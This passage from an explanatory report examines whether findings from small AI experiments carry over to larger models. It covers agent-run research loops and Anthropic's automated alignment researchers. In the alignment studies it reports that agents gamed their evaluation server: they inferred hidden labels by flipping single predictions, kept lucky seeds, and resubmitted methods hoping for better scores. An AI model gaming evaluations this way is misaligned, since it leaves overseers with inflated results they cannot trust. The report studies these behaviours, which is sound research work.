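*IsoCompute Playbook*, by Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), found that the best number of solutions for the model to write per problem also changes during training. The experiments took about 120,000 GPU-hours and covered three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. With 32 problems per batch, small numbers of solutions brought quick gains that soon levelled off, while larger numbers did better with more compute. Adding more solutions eventually stopped helping. On easy problems, 2,048 solutions per problem did not beat 512, and on hard problems the limit was lower.

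Khatri and colleagues found almost no effect from varying the number of solutions per problem between 8 and 32. But they kept the total batch size constant by using fewer problems as the number of solutions rose, whereas generating more solutions for a fixed 32 problems also enlarges the batch. They also tested a much narrower range.

In the largest published test of these methods, *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained models with 104 billion and 1 trillion parameters. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, the larger model scored 84.2% on the 2026 AIME mathematics competition and the smaller one 65.3%. This agrees with Khatri's finding that larger models have higher ceilings. Tang's team also adopted 32-bit calculation in the final layer and the attention softmax.

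The two teams report different results on stability. In Tang's comparison on the 104-billion-parameter model, CISPO learned fastest but was the least stable of four methods. Its reward collapsed unless the team added a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting far from an earlier copy of itself. ScaleRL uses CISPO without this penalty, and its training remained stable for 100,000 GPU-hours.

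The models' starting points probably explain much of this. Khatri's model had already learned from worked solutions, while Tang's had only been pretrained. After fine-tuning their model on its own shortened solutions, Tang and colleagues dropped the penalty too, and training remained stable. Problem difficulty also matters. Cheng, Xie and colleagues got the best results on easy problems with a KL penalty and a bonus for varied answers, but on hard problems the same additions made training unstable.

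A reported reversal between model sizes is less convincing. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared methods for training models after pretraining, including several that learn from fixed pairs of better and worse answers. One of these, SimPO, scored 38.7% on school mathematics at 1.5 billion parameters, well below the 54.4% from ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO was the best method tested, with 85.8% against 76.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. Li attributes the reversal to model size.

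Much of SimPO's lead over fine-tuning at 7 billion parameters may come from the format of the answers. Li's main test accepts only answers written in a set form. With more lenient scoring, SimPO's score falls by 4.9 points to about 80.9%, and fine-tuning's rises by 3.9 points to about 80.3%. Li did not run the reinforcement-learning methods above 1.5 billion parameters, so the study cannot show whether their ranking changes with model size.

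## Improvements that AI agents found on small language models

An AI agent that can edit code and start training runs can carry out hundreds of small experiments in a few days. In 2026 several teams used such agents to look for better architectures, optimizers and settings, then tried the results in larger models or longer runs. Many of the gains persisted, though they were often smaller, but some tuned settings stopped working or became harmful. The largest model in these tests had 1.3 billion parameters, far below frontier scale.

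### Edit, train for five minutes, keep what helps

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released the best-known of these systems, autoresearch, in March 2026. It needs only "One GPU, one file, one metric". The agent follows instructions that a person has written in a text file, changes the training code, and trains a small language model for five minutes. If the validation loss is lower than the best so far, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the earlier code and tries something else. One GPU can run about 12 experiments an hour, or nearly 300 a day.

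The program measures loss in bits per byte, which divides by the length of the text in bytes instead of tokens:

bits per byte = (loss per token × tokens) / (ln 2 × bytes).

A loss of 3.0 nats per token, with tokens that average 4.5 bytes, is about 0.96 bits per byte. Measuring loss in bits per byte allows fair comparisons between models that split text into tokens differently.

The agent compares single runs, so chance decides some close cases, and a lucky score becomes the one later changes have to beat. A change that helped at first can also become harmful once the code around it has changed. The company Prime Intellect found such changes after running agents on a related contest, scored by the number of steps a 124-million-parameter model needs to reach a fixed loss. Prime Intellect's baseline needed 3,250 steps. The company later removed components from one agent's best result and let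 the agent readjust some settings. This saved about 20 steps because some of the components had been slowing training.

### From 12 layers to 24

Karpathy ran a private version of the loop on nanochat, a compact program for training small chat models. In nanochat, the user chooses only the number of layers, called the depth, and the program works out the width, learning rates, training length and other settings. The agent worked on a model of depth 12. According to Fortune (2026), it ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied them to a model of depth 24.

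The test measured how long a model had to train, on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, to match the CORE score of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. CORE combines results from 22 benchmarks. nanochat's *Leaderboard* lists a training time of 2.02 hours before the agent's changes and 1.80 hours after them, a cut of 11%.

Most of the saving came from training on less text. Karpathy reduced the number of tokens per parameter from 9.5 to 8.7, which is 8% fewer tokens if the parameter count stayed the same. The remaining 3% or so must then have come from processing each token faster.

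There is fairly good evidence that the whole set of changes works at depth 24. CORE scores are noisy, and three of seven identical runs of the previous record fell below GPT-2's score of 0.2565. Karpathy therefore trained the new version five times. Its CORE score averaged 0.2690, well above GPT-2's, and its validation loss was slightly lower than the old record's (0.71808 against 0.71854 bits per byte). The runs do not show which of the 20 changes helped at depth 24. The leaderboard notes give no speedup for depth 12, so it is unclear whether the gain shrank at depth 24.

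A dataset suggested by a human contributor had saved more time a few days earlier. When Karpathy switched to it, the time fell 27%, from 2.76 to 2.02 hours.

Both models are very small. The depth-12 model is about the size of GPT-1, which had 117 million parameters, and trains in about five minutes. The model page for *nanochat d24* lists a width of 1,536 and about 604 million parameters in lookup tables that need almost no computation. A depth-24 model has about 1.4 billion parameters including these tables, but only about 730 million account for most of the computation. The 1.80-hour run took about 3 × 10^19 operations. A frontier run of 10^25 operations takes about 300,000 times as many.

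The design of nanochat probably helped the changes carry over. Karpathy had earlier tuned the batch size at depth 12 and found that half a million tokens worked well. At depth 26, a million tokens worked better and helped cut the training time from 2.91 to 2.76 hours. He then added a rule that calculates the batch size from the depth. So when the agent started work, nanochat already adjusted at least one setting that would have been wrong for the large model if it had been tuned only on the small one.

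### Ten-minute searches and one-hour runs

Training a model for longer can undo an agent's improvements, even if the model's size stays the same. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) adapted Karpathy's program into a benchmark for research agents. Its reference model has 50 million parameters. Each search could run 100 experiments of up to ten minutes, and aimed to reduce one quantity, such as training time, memory use or parameter count, while keeping the loss below 1.05 bits per byte.

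The reference program took 600 seconds to reach the required loss, and the agents' fastest program took 210. In another search, the agents cut the model from 50 million to 13 million parameters.

Chen and colleagues then took six winning programs and trained each from scratch for an hour, with no further changes. The table shows how long each program stayed ahead of the reference and its final loss. The second column lists the systems that directed the agents.

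| Cost the search reduced | System | Ahead until | Bits per byte after 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference) | – | – | 0.9295 |
| Training time | Sequential Search | 44 min | 0.9662 |
| Training time | AutoScientists | 46 min | 0.9647 |
| Training tokens | GEAR | 51 min | 0.9478 |
| Training tokens | Sequential Search | 42 min | 0.9765 |
| Training updates | AutoScientists | not stated | 0.9409 |
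| Training updates | Sequential Search | not stated | 0.9365 |

Four of the six programs stayed ahead of the reference for more than four times as long as the search runs had lasted. In 30 minutes, the AutoScientists program for training time reached a loss that the reference took almost 46 minutes to reach. But after an hour, all six programs were behind the reference.

The learning-rate schedules explain much of this. The agents had chosen schedules that suited short runs. In the AutoScientists program, the learning rate fell to zero after about 24 minutes, so the model stopped learning and its loss was the same at 60 minutes as at 30. In the GEAR program, the rate fell to 2% of its peak after about 27 minutes, so the model learned very slowly for the second half of the hour.

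The same schedules probably exaggerate the early lead, since loss drops as the learning rate falls. At 30 minutes, the agents' programs had already lowered their rates, while the reference seems to have been on a one-hour schedule, since its loss was still dropping quickly near the end. A reference with a 30-minute schedule would have been harder to beat. Rerunning the agents' programs with their schedules stretched to an hour would show whether the agents' other changes still help.

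Another experiment by Chen and colleagues comes close to that test. They gave an agent a library of the ideas from all the searches, this time with an hour of training per experiment. The resulting model reached 0.9112 bits per byte, compared with 0.9295 for a reference model with the same number of parameters. With equal training compute, its training loss was 2.8% lower.

More than half of the improvement came from a step that shared one lookup table among several layers and moved capacity between the feed-forward layers. Later steps changed where the model used the table and split each feed-forward layer into two narrower ones. Ideas from ten-minute runs were therefore still useful in hour-long runs, once the agent could adapt them. However, the agent selected the winning model by its result in an hour-long run, and the model never got larger.

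### Image-model settings that reversed

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, August 2026) describes a case in which the model did get larger. Safdar and Saadeldin asked one agent to improve an unusual image classifier, whose attention compares channels (the different features computed from an image) instead of regions of the image. Over ten weeks and about 2,400 GPU-hours, the agent ran roughly 100 experiments, changing one thing at a time. It started with a model of about 5.8 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in 10 classes, then moved to a 22-million-parameter model on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

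Three settings that the agent had removed from the smaller model helped the larger one. The table shows how much each setting changed accuracy, in percentage points.

| Setting | What it does | 5.8M model, CIFAR-10 | 22M model, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | Trains on blends of two images | −0.68 | +0.77 |
| Label smoothing | Gives wrong classes a small target probability | −0.13 | +0.30 |
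| Drop-path | Skips random layers during training | −0.46 | +0.60 |

The agent carried its old choices into the larger model and began retesting them only after the researchers told it to retune the training recipe at the new scale. It then needed several experiments to recover. It had logged every result, but the log didn't indicate that a result might hold only for the model and dataset it was measured on. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest recording those conditions beside each finding and automatically retesting the most important findings when the conditions change.

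The experiment cannot show how much of the reversal came from model size rather than the dataset. All three settings make it harder for a model to memorise its training images. A larger model can memorise more, so it should benefit more from these settings. But CIFAR-100 also has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, which makes memorisation a bigger problem for models of any size. Training the 22-million-parameter model on CIFAR-10 with and without the three settings would separate the two causes. The evidence for label smoothing is also weak, because 0.13 points is only 13 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images.

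The agent did worse again when the researchers moved it to ImageNet, a much larger image collection, without making the starting model bigger. Only 2 of its 18 changes improved accuracy, compared with about a third in the earlier phases. The best model was 0.26 points more accurate than the starting one and had 20% more parameters.

### An optimizer tested at four sizes during the search

Agents can also test candidates at several model sizes during the search. In *OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), agents propose optimizers, write them in a restricted programming language, and test them on language models. Candidates that do well move up through models of 50, 96, 201 and 514 million parameters. The scoring gives most weight to the largest size, so a method that works only in the smallest models should drop out.

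The winner, RS-MR, is a modified Muon. Its update is

U = s ⊙ a ⊙ polar(rownorm(m)) / α,

where m is the running average of the gradient, polar(…) is Muon's step of making the singular values equal, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The rownorm step first rescales every row of m to the same size. The factor α, between 1 and 1.3, reduces the whole update. The gates s and a, between 0 and 1, reduce it further in blocks of the matrix where the current gradient disagrees with the running average or with the proposed update.

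For the final test, the team trained nanochat at depth 21 on 3.15 billion tokens, which took about 10^19 operations. The model has 1.1 billion parameters, of which nanochat counts 546 million when it sets the training length. RS-MR reached 0.7984 bits per byte and Muon 0.8029, a difference of 0.57%. If loss falls as C^(−0.05), where C is training compute, Muon would need about 1.1 times as much compute to match RS-MR. RS-MR was ahead at every checkpoint and used 0.4% more optimizer memory.

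This gain is uncertain, partly because the team used the same test to choose the winner and to measure the gain, which favours a candidate that was lucky in its run. This effect is probably small, since all ten candidates in that test beat Muon. A larger concern is that RS-MR takes smaller steps than Muon at the same learning rate, because the gates and α can only shrink the update. A Muon run with a lower learning rate would show whether smaller steps alone give the same benefit.

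The AdamW baseline almost certainly had poor settings, and Muon's may not have been ideal either. AdamW finished at 0.8984, so far behind Muon that the gap would amount to a ninefold speedup at the same exponent. In a careful comparison, however, Wen and colleagues found no optimizer more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW.

The final test was also a smaller step up from the search than the model's size suggests. The model had about twice as many total parameters as the one in the last search stage, and it trained on about six tokens per parameter, roughly half of what nanochat treats as compute-optimal. Li and colleagues call for tests with larger models and longer training.

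### A linear-attention design tested at 1.3 billion parameters

In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (October 2026), Liu, An and colleagues made a larger jump in scale. They set up a team of 16 agents, each given a description of a different scientific field, such as dynamical systems or Bayesian filtering. The agents tested 63 designs, all at 150 million parameters. The researchers then trained the best one at 1.3 billion parameters.

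The agents started from Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), a linear-attention model that updates its state matrix with a form of the delta rule. They added a vector that stores information shared by all queries. The model predicts each new value from the vector and the matrix together, corrects the vector first, and then uses the matrix to correct the remaining error. The agents had earlier tried correcting the matrix first, which improved text prediction but made reasoning and retrieval worse.

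Liu and colleagues call the result Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN). At each size, they trained both designs with the same compute, enough for about 13.5 billion tokens at the smaller size and 87 billion at the larger.

| Test | GDN2, 150M | CFDN, 150M | GDN2, 1.3B | CFDN, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText perplexity (lower is better) | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| LAMBADA perplexity (lower is better) | 54.74 | 52.33 | 11.22 | 11.04 |
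| Common-sense questions, % | 43.60 | 43.29 | 52.65 | 54.53 |
| Finding planted text, % | 25.79 | 29.76 | 66.86 | 67.29 |
| Retrieval from real texts, % | not tested | not tested | 32.52 | 33.41 |

CFDN was ahead on every measure at 1.3 billion parameters, but its lead in text prediction had narrowed. The difference in loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio of perplexities, fell from 0.032 to 0.020 on WikiText and from 0.045 to 0.016 on LAMBADA. The speedup may have shrunk less than the difference in loss did, because a larger model usually needs more additional compute to reduce its loss by a given amount.

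CFDN's lead over GDN2 in finding planted text almost disappeared. On the quick version of the test that the agents used during their search, CFDN scored 50.0% and GDN2 28.9%. This lead of 21 points shrank to 4 on the full test at the same model size, and to 0.4 at 1.3 billion parameters. Most of the lead was therefore lost before the model grew. The agents had used the quick test to guide their designs, and picking the best of 63 designs also favours one with a lucky score.

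On common-sense questions, CFDN scored slightly below GDN2 at 150 million parameters and 1.9 points above it at 1.3 billion. Part of that lead comes from GDN2 being a weak baseline at the larger size, where it scored about a point below the original Gated DeltaNet, which it had beaten at 150 million. CFDN's lead over the best of the older designs was 0.6 points, which could be noise because the comparison used only one model of each design.

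The choice of test also affected which design the agents found. In a separate search that rewarded only text prediction, they found a model that had a much better LAMBADA perplexity (46.4) than CFDN but scored lower on common-sense questions and planted text. Liu and colleagues point out that autoresearch also judges changes by text prediction alone.

### Tuned settings and structural changes

In these cases, structural ideas carried over somewhat better than tuned settings. The learning-rate schedules in Auto-Research Arena failed in longer training runs, and three settings reversed in the image model. CFDN still beat its baseline when compute was scaled up about 50 times, and the Arena ideas for sharing and rearranging layers helped in runs six times as long. At both model sizes in the image study, the agent also found that a deeper model beat a wider one with the same number of parameters.

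A plausible reason for this difference is that the best learning rate or schedule depends on the model's size and the length of training, so an agent that tunes it precisely in five-minute runs is fitting it to those runs. A structural change can remove a limitation that exists at every size, although its settings may still need adjustment. But structural changes can also fail badly in larger models, as hyper-connections did.

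Karpathy's results are the main exception. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) reports that the first round's finds included a missing scaling factor in attention and a lack of regularization on some of the lookup tables. These changes are closer to corrections and tuning than to new architecture, and together they carried over from depth 12 to depth 24. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* describes fine adjustments that affect one another and are easy for a person to miss. A setting can carry over if the program scales it correctly, or if the value it replaced was a mistake.

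A second round cut the time further, from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. On an online forum, achierius and karpathy (2026) discussed whether the agent was doing research or only tuning. Karpathy replied that the agent had also added two working architectural changes in this round. The smear gate mixes information from the previous token into the current one, and backout lets the model subtract what earlier layers contributed before it makes a prediction. The round also included a lot of tuning, so the 8% saving doesn't show how much the architectural changes contributed.

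The agent did not invent these structures. Karpathy had told it to look for ideas in a contest in which people try to train a small GPT model quickly. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a post from October 2025, lists both structures, with a warning that not everything in the contest will work at larger scales. Structural ideas may look more reliable partly because people had already tested and selected some of them.

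The comparison is also uneven because the agent in the Arena library experiment could adapt several of the structural ideas during one-hour runs, while the failed schedules came from programs that nobody was allowed to change. A fairer test would take one successful set of changes, such as those from the second autoresearch round, and train the larger model separately with only the tuned settings, only the structural changes, and both.

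### The largest confirmed gain

The 1.3-billion-parameter CFDN run appears to be the largest public confirmation of an agent-found improvement to how a language model is built or trained. It took about 7 × 10^20 operations. Karpathy's depth-24 model has slightly more parameters if the lookup tables are counted, but it used less than a twentieth of the compute. A frontier run of 10^25 operations uses about 15,000 times as much compute as the CFDN run.

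Agents have also sped up kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists such work by AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover alongside the nanochat result. A faster kernel can do the same calculation without changing what the model learns, so developers can check it directly on the operations of a large model. Anthropic has tried methods from its automated alignment researchers on a production model, but those methods do not make pretraining more efficient.

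## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers on small and production models

Anthropic has published two studies in which Claude agents did alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. In the first, from April 2026, the agents found methods that worked very well on a 4-billion-parameter model, but one of the best brought no measurable gain on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. In the second, from August 2026, the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had practised on. The Sonnet 4 test differed from the small-model experiments in several ways besides model size, so the failure may have had little to do with scale.

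### A weak teacher and a strong student

Developers train chat assistants partly on people's judgements of which answers are better. This becomes difficult when people cannot check a model's work, such as a million lines of complicated code. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) proposed studying this problem by using a small model in place of the human supervisor and a larger model in place of the system that knows more than its supervisor.

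Researchers first train the small model, the weak teacher, on correct labels. The teacher then labels new examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers train the large model, the strong student, on those labels. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on correct labels to find its ceiling, the accuracy it reaches with perfect supervision. In the notation of *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), slightly shortened, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is

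PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 70% has recovered half of the 20-point gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A student with a PGR of 0.23 would be right 64.6% of the time, and one with a PGR of 0.97 would be right 79.4% of the time. If the gap were only 5 points, each point of accuracy would change the PGR by 0.2, so noise could easily be mistaken for progress.

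A student can beat its teacher because pretraining has taught it much of what it needs, and the teacher's labels only have to elicit that knowledge. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. Adding a loss term that rewarded confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much worse for predicting which chat answer people prefer, and no method worked in every setting. The team developed its methods without using GPT-4 or about half of the language tasks, which it held back to test whether the methods transferred.

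### Nine agents and 800 hours

Anthropic's agents worked on the chat-preference task, where weak-to-strong training had done badly. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, both from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each training run took less than two hours. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23.

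Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting direction, and they shared their findings and code. They sent predictions to a server that held the correct labels and returned a PGR. After five days and 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000, their best method had reached 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that in a comparison run without assigned directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score.

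The 0.97 score is probably somewhat too high because the agents could submit as often as they liked. One agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the best-scoring one, and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out hidden labels by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but the best of many scores still tends to be inflated by luck.

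### How the best methods worked

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. The 0.97 method is not among them.

The method that scored 0.93 first looks for a pattern in the student's internal activity that separates better answers from worse ones, without using any labels. It then trains mostly on examples where this pattern and the teacher favour the same answer. Next, it makes small random changes to the student's parameters and moves towards those that make the student confident and consistent, meaning its preference stays the same when the two answers swap places. The final prediction combines 16 such students, leaving out the most extreme votes.

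The method that Anthropic later tried on Sonnet 4 had a PGR of 0.78. It treats the teacher as an unreliable witness and corrects its labels with Bayes' rule. Before any training, it asks the student which answer is better, using several wordings and both orders. It also estimates how often the teacher is wrong on examples of each kind. Then it combines the two:

odds that A is better = student's odds for A × P(teacher's label | A is better) / P(teacher's label | B is better).

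Suppose the student gives A an 80% chance of being better, or odds of 4 to 1, and the teacher labels B as better. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on such examples, the odds for A fall to 4 × 0.4/0.6, or about 2.7 to 1. The corrected label is therefore A, with a probability of 73%. The student trains on these corrected labels, and its new predictions help correct the labels again, for two rounds.

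The correction depends on the student assigning one answer a clearly higher probability. If it gives A only a 52% chance, the same calculation leaves B ahead with 58%. The teacher's label alone would have given B 60%, so the method barely changes B's probability.

### Mathematics, code and Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues tried two of the methods on new tasks, checking mathematical answers and checking code. They could retune settings but not change the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the best human-tuned method's score on code. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained judgement, which was much weaker on code than on mathematics.

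The researchers tried the label-correcting method on Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's production training system, using data about which chat answers are more helpful. Their best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Accounts of this result often make the drop look steeper than the evidence allows. According to the full report, the method tested on Sonnet 4 was the one that scored 0.78, although Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe it as the agents' most effective method. A fall from 0.97 to nothing therefore combines the results of two different methods. Anthropic also gives the Sonnet 4 result in points rather than as a PGR, and nobody outside the company can convert it because Anthropic does not say how large the gap between teacher and ceiling was.

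The researchers' explanation is that Sonnet 4's preferences between the two answers were too weak to correct many labels, as in the 52% case above. They had asked the model to reply with a single token, A or B. They suspect that letting it reason first, or comparing the probabilities it gives to the full answers, would have produced clearer preferences. The production data may also have contained more pairs of similarly good answers, which would weaken any model's preferences.

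Anthropic's more general explanation is that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with. The code result supports this, because the PGR fell by half when only the task changed, not the size of the models. Some of the agents' shortcuts clearly depended on the data. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and ignored the teacher. Wen and colleagues warn that such tricks still worked on their harder test questions, so passing a test like this doesn't prove that a method is general.

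Size may have contributed too, but the Sonnet 4 test cannot show how much, because the model family, data and training system changed along with the size, and the test covered only one idea. Running the same method on larger Qwen students, with the same teacher and data, would isolate the effect of size. Running it on a small model in Anthropic's production system would show how much the other changes matter.

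Wen and colleagues also expect some methods that fail on small models to work on larger ones. Ideas based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed with the 4-billion-parameter student, which was too weak to use them. The agents may therefore have discarded methods that would have helped Sonnet 4.

### Ten alignment failures

In the August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 a broader set of problems. Each team of five agents worked on one kind of bad behaviour in a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents could not use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model.

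Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method had closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks, the geometric mean is 43%. If it closes none of the gap on one of them, the mean is zero, so a method has to help on every benchmark.

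For each failure, the table shows the best result on the small model and which larger model the researchers then tried a leading method on.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed | Small model → larger model | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Games the measure of success | 96% | Qwen 2B → Qwen 4B | 2 |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false | 82% | Gemma 2B → Gemma 9B | 4.5 |
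| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% | Qwen 2B → Qwen 4B | 2 |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with disguised harmful requests | 67% | Phi 3.8B → Olmo 7B | 1.8 |
| Social bias | Lets demographics shape its writing | 60% | Olmo 7B → Phi 14B | 2 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | 57% | Phi 3.8B → Phi 14B | 3.7 |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions for advantage | 41% | Llama 3B → Phi 14B | 4.7 |
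| Hallucination | Adds claims its source doesn't support | 40% | Llama 3B → Llama 8B | 2.7 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Sounds sure when it does not know | 39% | Olmo 7B → Phi 14B | 2 |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's mistaken belief | 26% | Qwen 2B → Qwen 4B | 2 |

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark withheld from the agents. These gains carried over to the larger models, including in the four pairs that switched to a different model family. The researchers had used the withheld benchmark to choose which leading method to try on the larger model, so it was not a completely independent test.

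Petri provided a cleaner test because nobody had used it to choose these methods. In Petri, one AI system invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the response. The methods reduced the bad behaviour in almost every case, at both model sizes.

This is better evidence of transfer than the single Sonnet 4 trial, but it covers a narrow range of model sizes. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, and six of the ten increases in size were about twofold or less. The methods may also have adapted to the larger models automatically. About three quarters of all the methods the agents proposed trained a model partly on its own answers, so a larger model would generate new training data suited to it.

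### Why several benchmarks helped

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when agents have only one benchmark to improve. On prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the agents had not seen, it widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed 2.0% of it on the other. Three other teams worked on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark, and their winning methods barely changed results on average on the tests they had not optimised for.

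The model was the same in each comparison, so these methods failed to generalise even without a change in model size. In April, the agents had searched with a single chat task, and Wen and colleagues had recommended using several in future. The August result supports that advice, but it doesn't show that more benchmarks would have made the method work on Sonnet 4.

Every winning method lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and for five alignment failures the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. The researchers' check did not reject these methods because, with only 200 test prompts, it reliably caught only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. The first version of the paper described general capability as preserved, and the revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, described it as "largely" preserved.

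Much of the agents' advantage came from repeated testing. Their best methods beat the best ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures that the researchers tackled, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not test or revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Some agents also tried to exploit noise in the scores. Of 1,601 attempts, 39 were flagged as cheating, and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

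### Working directly on Claude Opus 4.8

The August study also included a production test, but of a different kind from the one on Sonnet 4. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 received an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The checkpoint had been through some initial training but not most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent could create training data but could not change the training method. Over about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 solutions on the checkpoint itself and used the Petri scores to decide what to try next.

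The best solution used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but the comparison favours the agent because production training has to cover far more than ten failures. The agent was also optimising against the same Petri audit that produced the 65% figure, and the single-benchmark experiments show that such a score can badly overstate general improvement. The researchers did not check whether the gain would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

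In two week-long experiments, agents also worked directly on larger open models, twelve on one with 32 billion parameters and another twelve on one with 72 billion. On Petri's scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the average score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the larger. Each agent had eight GPUs. For the 32-billion-parameter model, that comes to about 47 GPU-hours for each scored version, compared with half a GPU-hour of training per method in the small experiments.

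These results show that agents can make progress on a large model when they can train and test it dozens or hundreds of times. They are not evidence that methods found on small models transfer to large ones, because the agents never had to rely on a small model's results. A direct test of transfer would apply the best methods from the 2- to 7-billion-parameter models, unchanged, to the Opus 4.8 checkpoint and compare the result with the 65% the agent reached by working on the checkpoint itself.

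## What makes a small experiment predict a large one

The failures described so far have at least six causes, and some of them have little to do with model size. The table groups the main cases by likely cause and lists a check that could have exposed each problem earlier.

| Likely cause | What goes wrong | Cases | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly scaled settings | The larger model or longer run needs a different learning rate, weight decay or schedule | Xiao's learning-rate rules; part of Muon's shrinking speedup; the agents' ten-minute schedules | Halve and double each setting at the larger size |
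| Noise | A lucky run looks like an improvement | Softpick and HybridNorm at 1.2 billion parameters | Repeat with new random seeds |
| Different scaling slopes | The gain steadily shrinks or grows | LConv; the LSTM | Compare at several widely spaced sizes |
| New instabilities | A signal that stays small in a shallow model or short run keeps growing | Hyper-connections; attention scores under Muon | Track internal values and match the large model's depth |
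| Misleading metrics | The test misses the skill that suffers | MiniMax's hybrids; sigmoid attention | Use harder or longer tests at the same size |
| Fitting to one setup | The method exploits one dataset, model or codebase | Jailbreak defences tuned on one benchmark; label correction on Sonnet 4 | Change the data or codebase at the same size |

Several cases could go in more than one row. Muon's shrinking speedup, for example, may also reflect a real difference in slope. Researchers can catch noise, misleading metrics and fitting to one setup without training a larger model. Differences in slope and new instabilities appear only when something is scaled up, though it may be depth or training length rather than parameter count.

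### Hundreds of settings per size

Small models have a reputation for producing unreliable scaling laws. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) blame this on poor tuning. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, checked the fits at 67 and 134 million, and tested them at 268 million.

At each model size, the team trained models with randomly chosen hyperparameters and fitted the scaling law to the best results. With 4 configurations per size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the results were still too scattered for a reliable fit. With 64, a law emerged but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate.

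Small models need so many attempts because few configurations work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If a share p of configurations is good enough, the chance that n random attempts include at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Four attempts succeed 28% of the time at the smaller size and 73% of the time at the larger. When tuning is this unreliable, each small model's loss lies above its true best by a different amount, which can give the fitted curve the wrong slope.

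A margin of 0.1 bits per character is also wide, equal to about 0.3 in loss per token when tokens average 4.5 characters. Muon's lead over AdamW at 130 million parameters was only 0.065, and measuring a difference that small takes much more careful tuning.

The benefit of further attempts depends on how many hyperparameters matter independently. Near the best configuration, loss rises roughly with the square of the distance from it. If γ hyperparameters matter, the distance of the closest of M random attempts is proportional to M^(−1/γ), so the excess loss shrinks as M^(−2/γ). Quadrupling the number of attempts halves the excess loss when γ = 4 and cuts it to a sixteenth when γ = 1. Lourie and colleagues estimated that γ falls as models grow, eventually to about 1.

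Other choices mattered less for whether a scaling law appeared. Six ways of counting parameters all gave a reasonable curve. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut the squared prediction error by 98%, but a recognisable law appeared without it.

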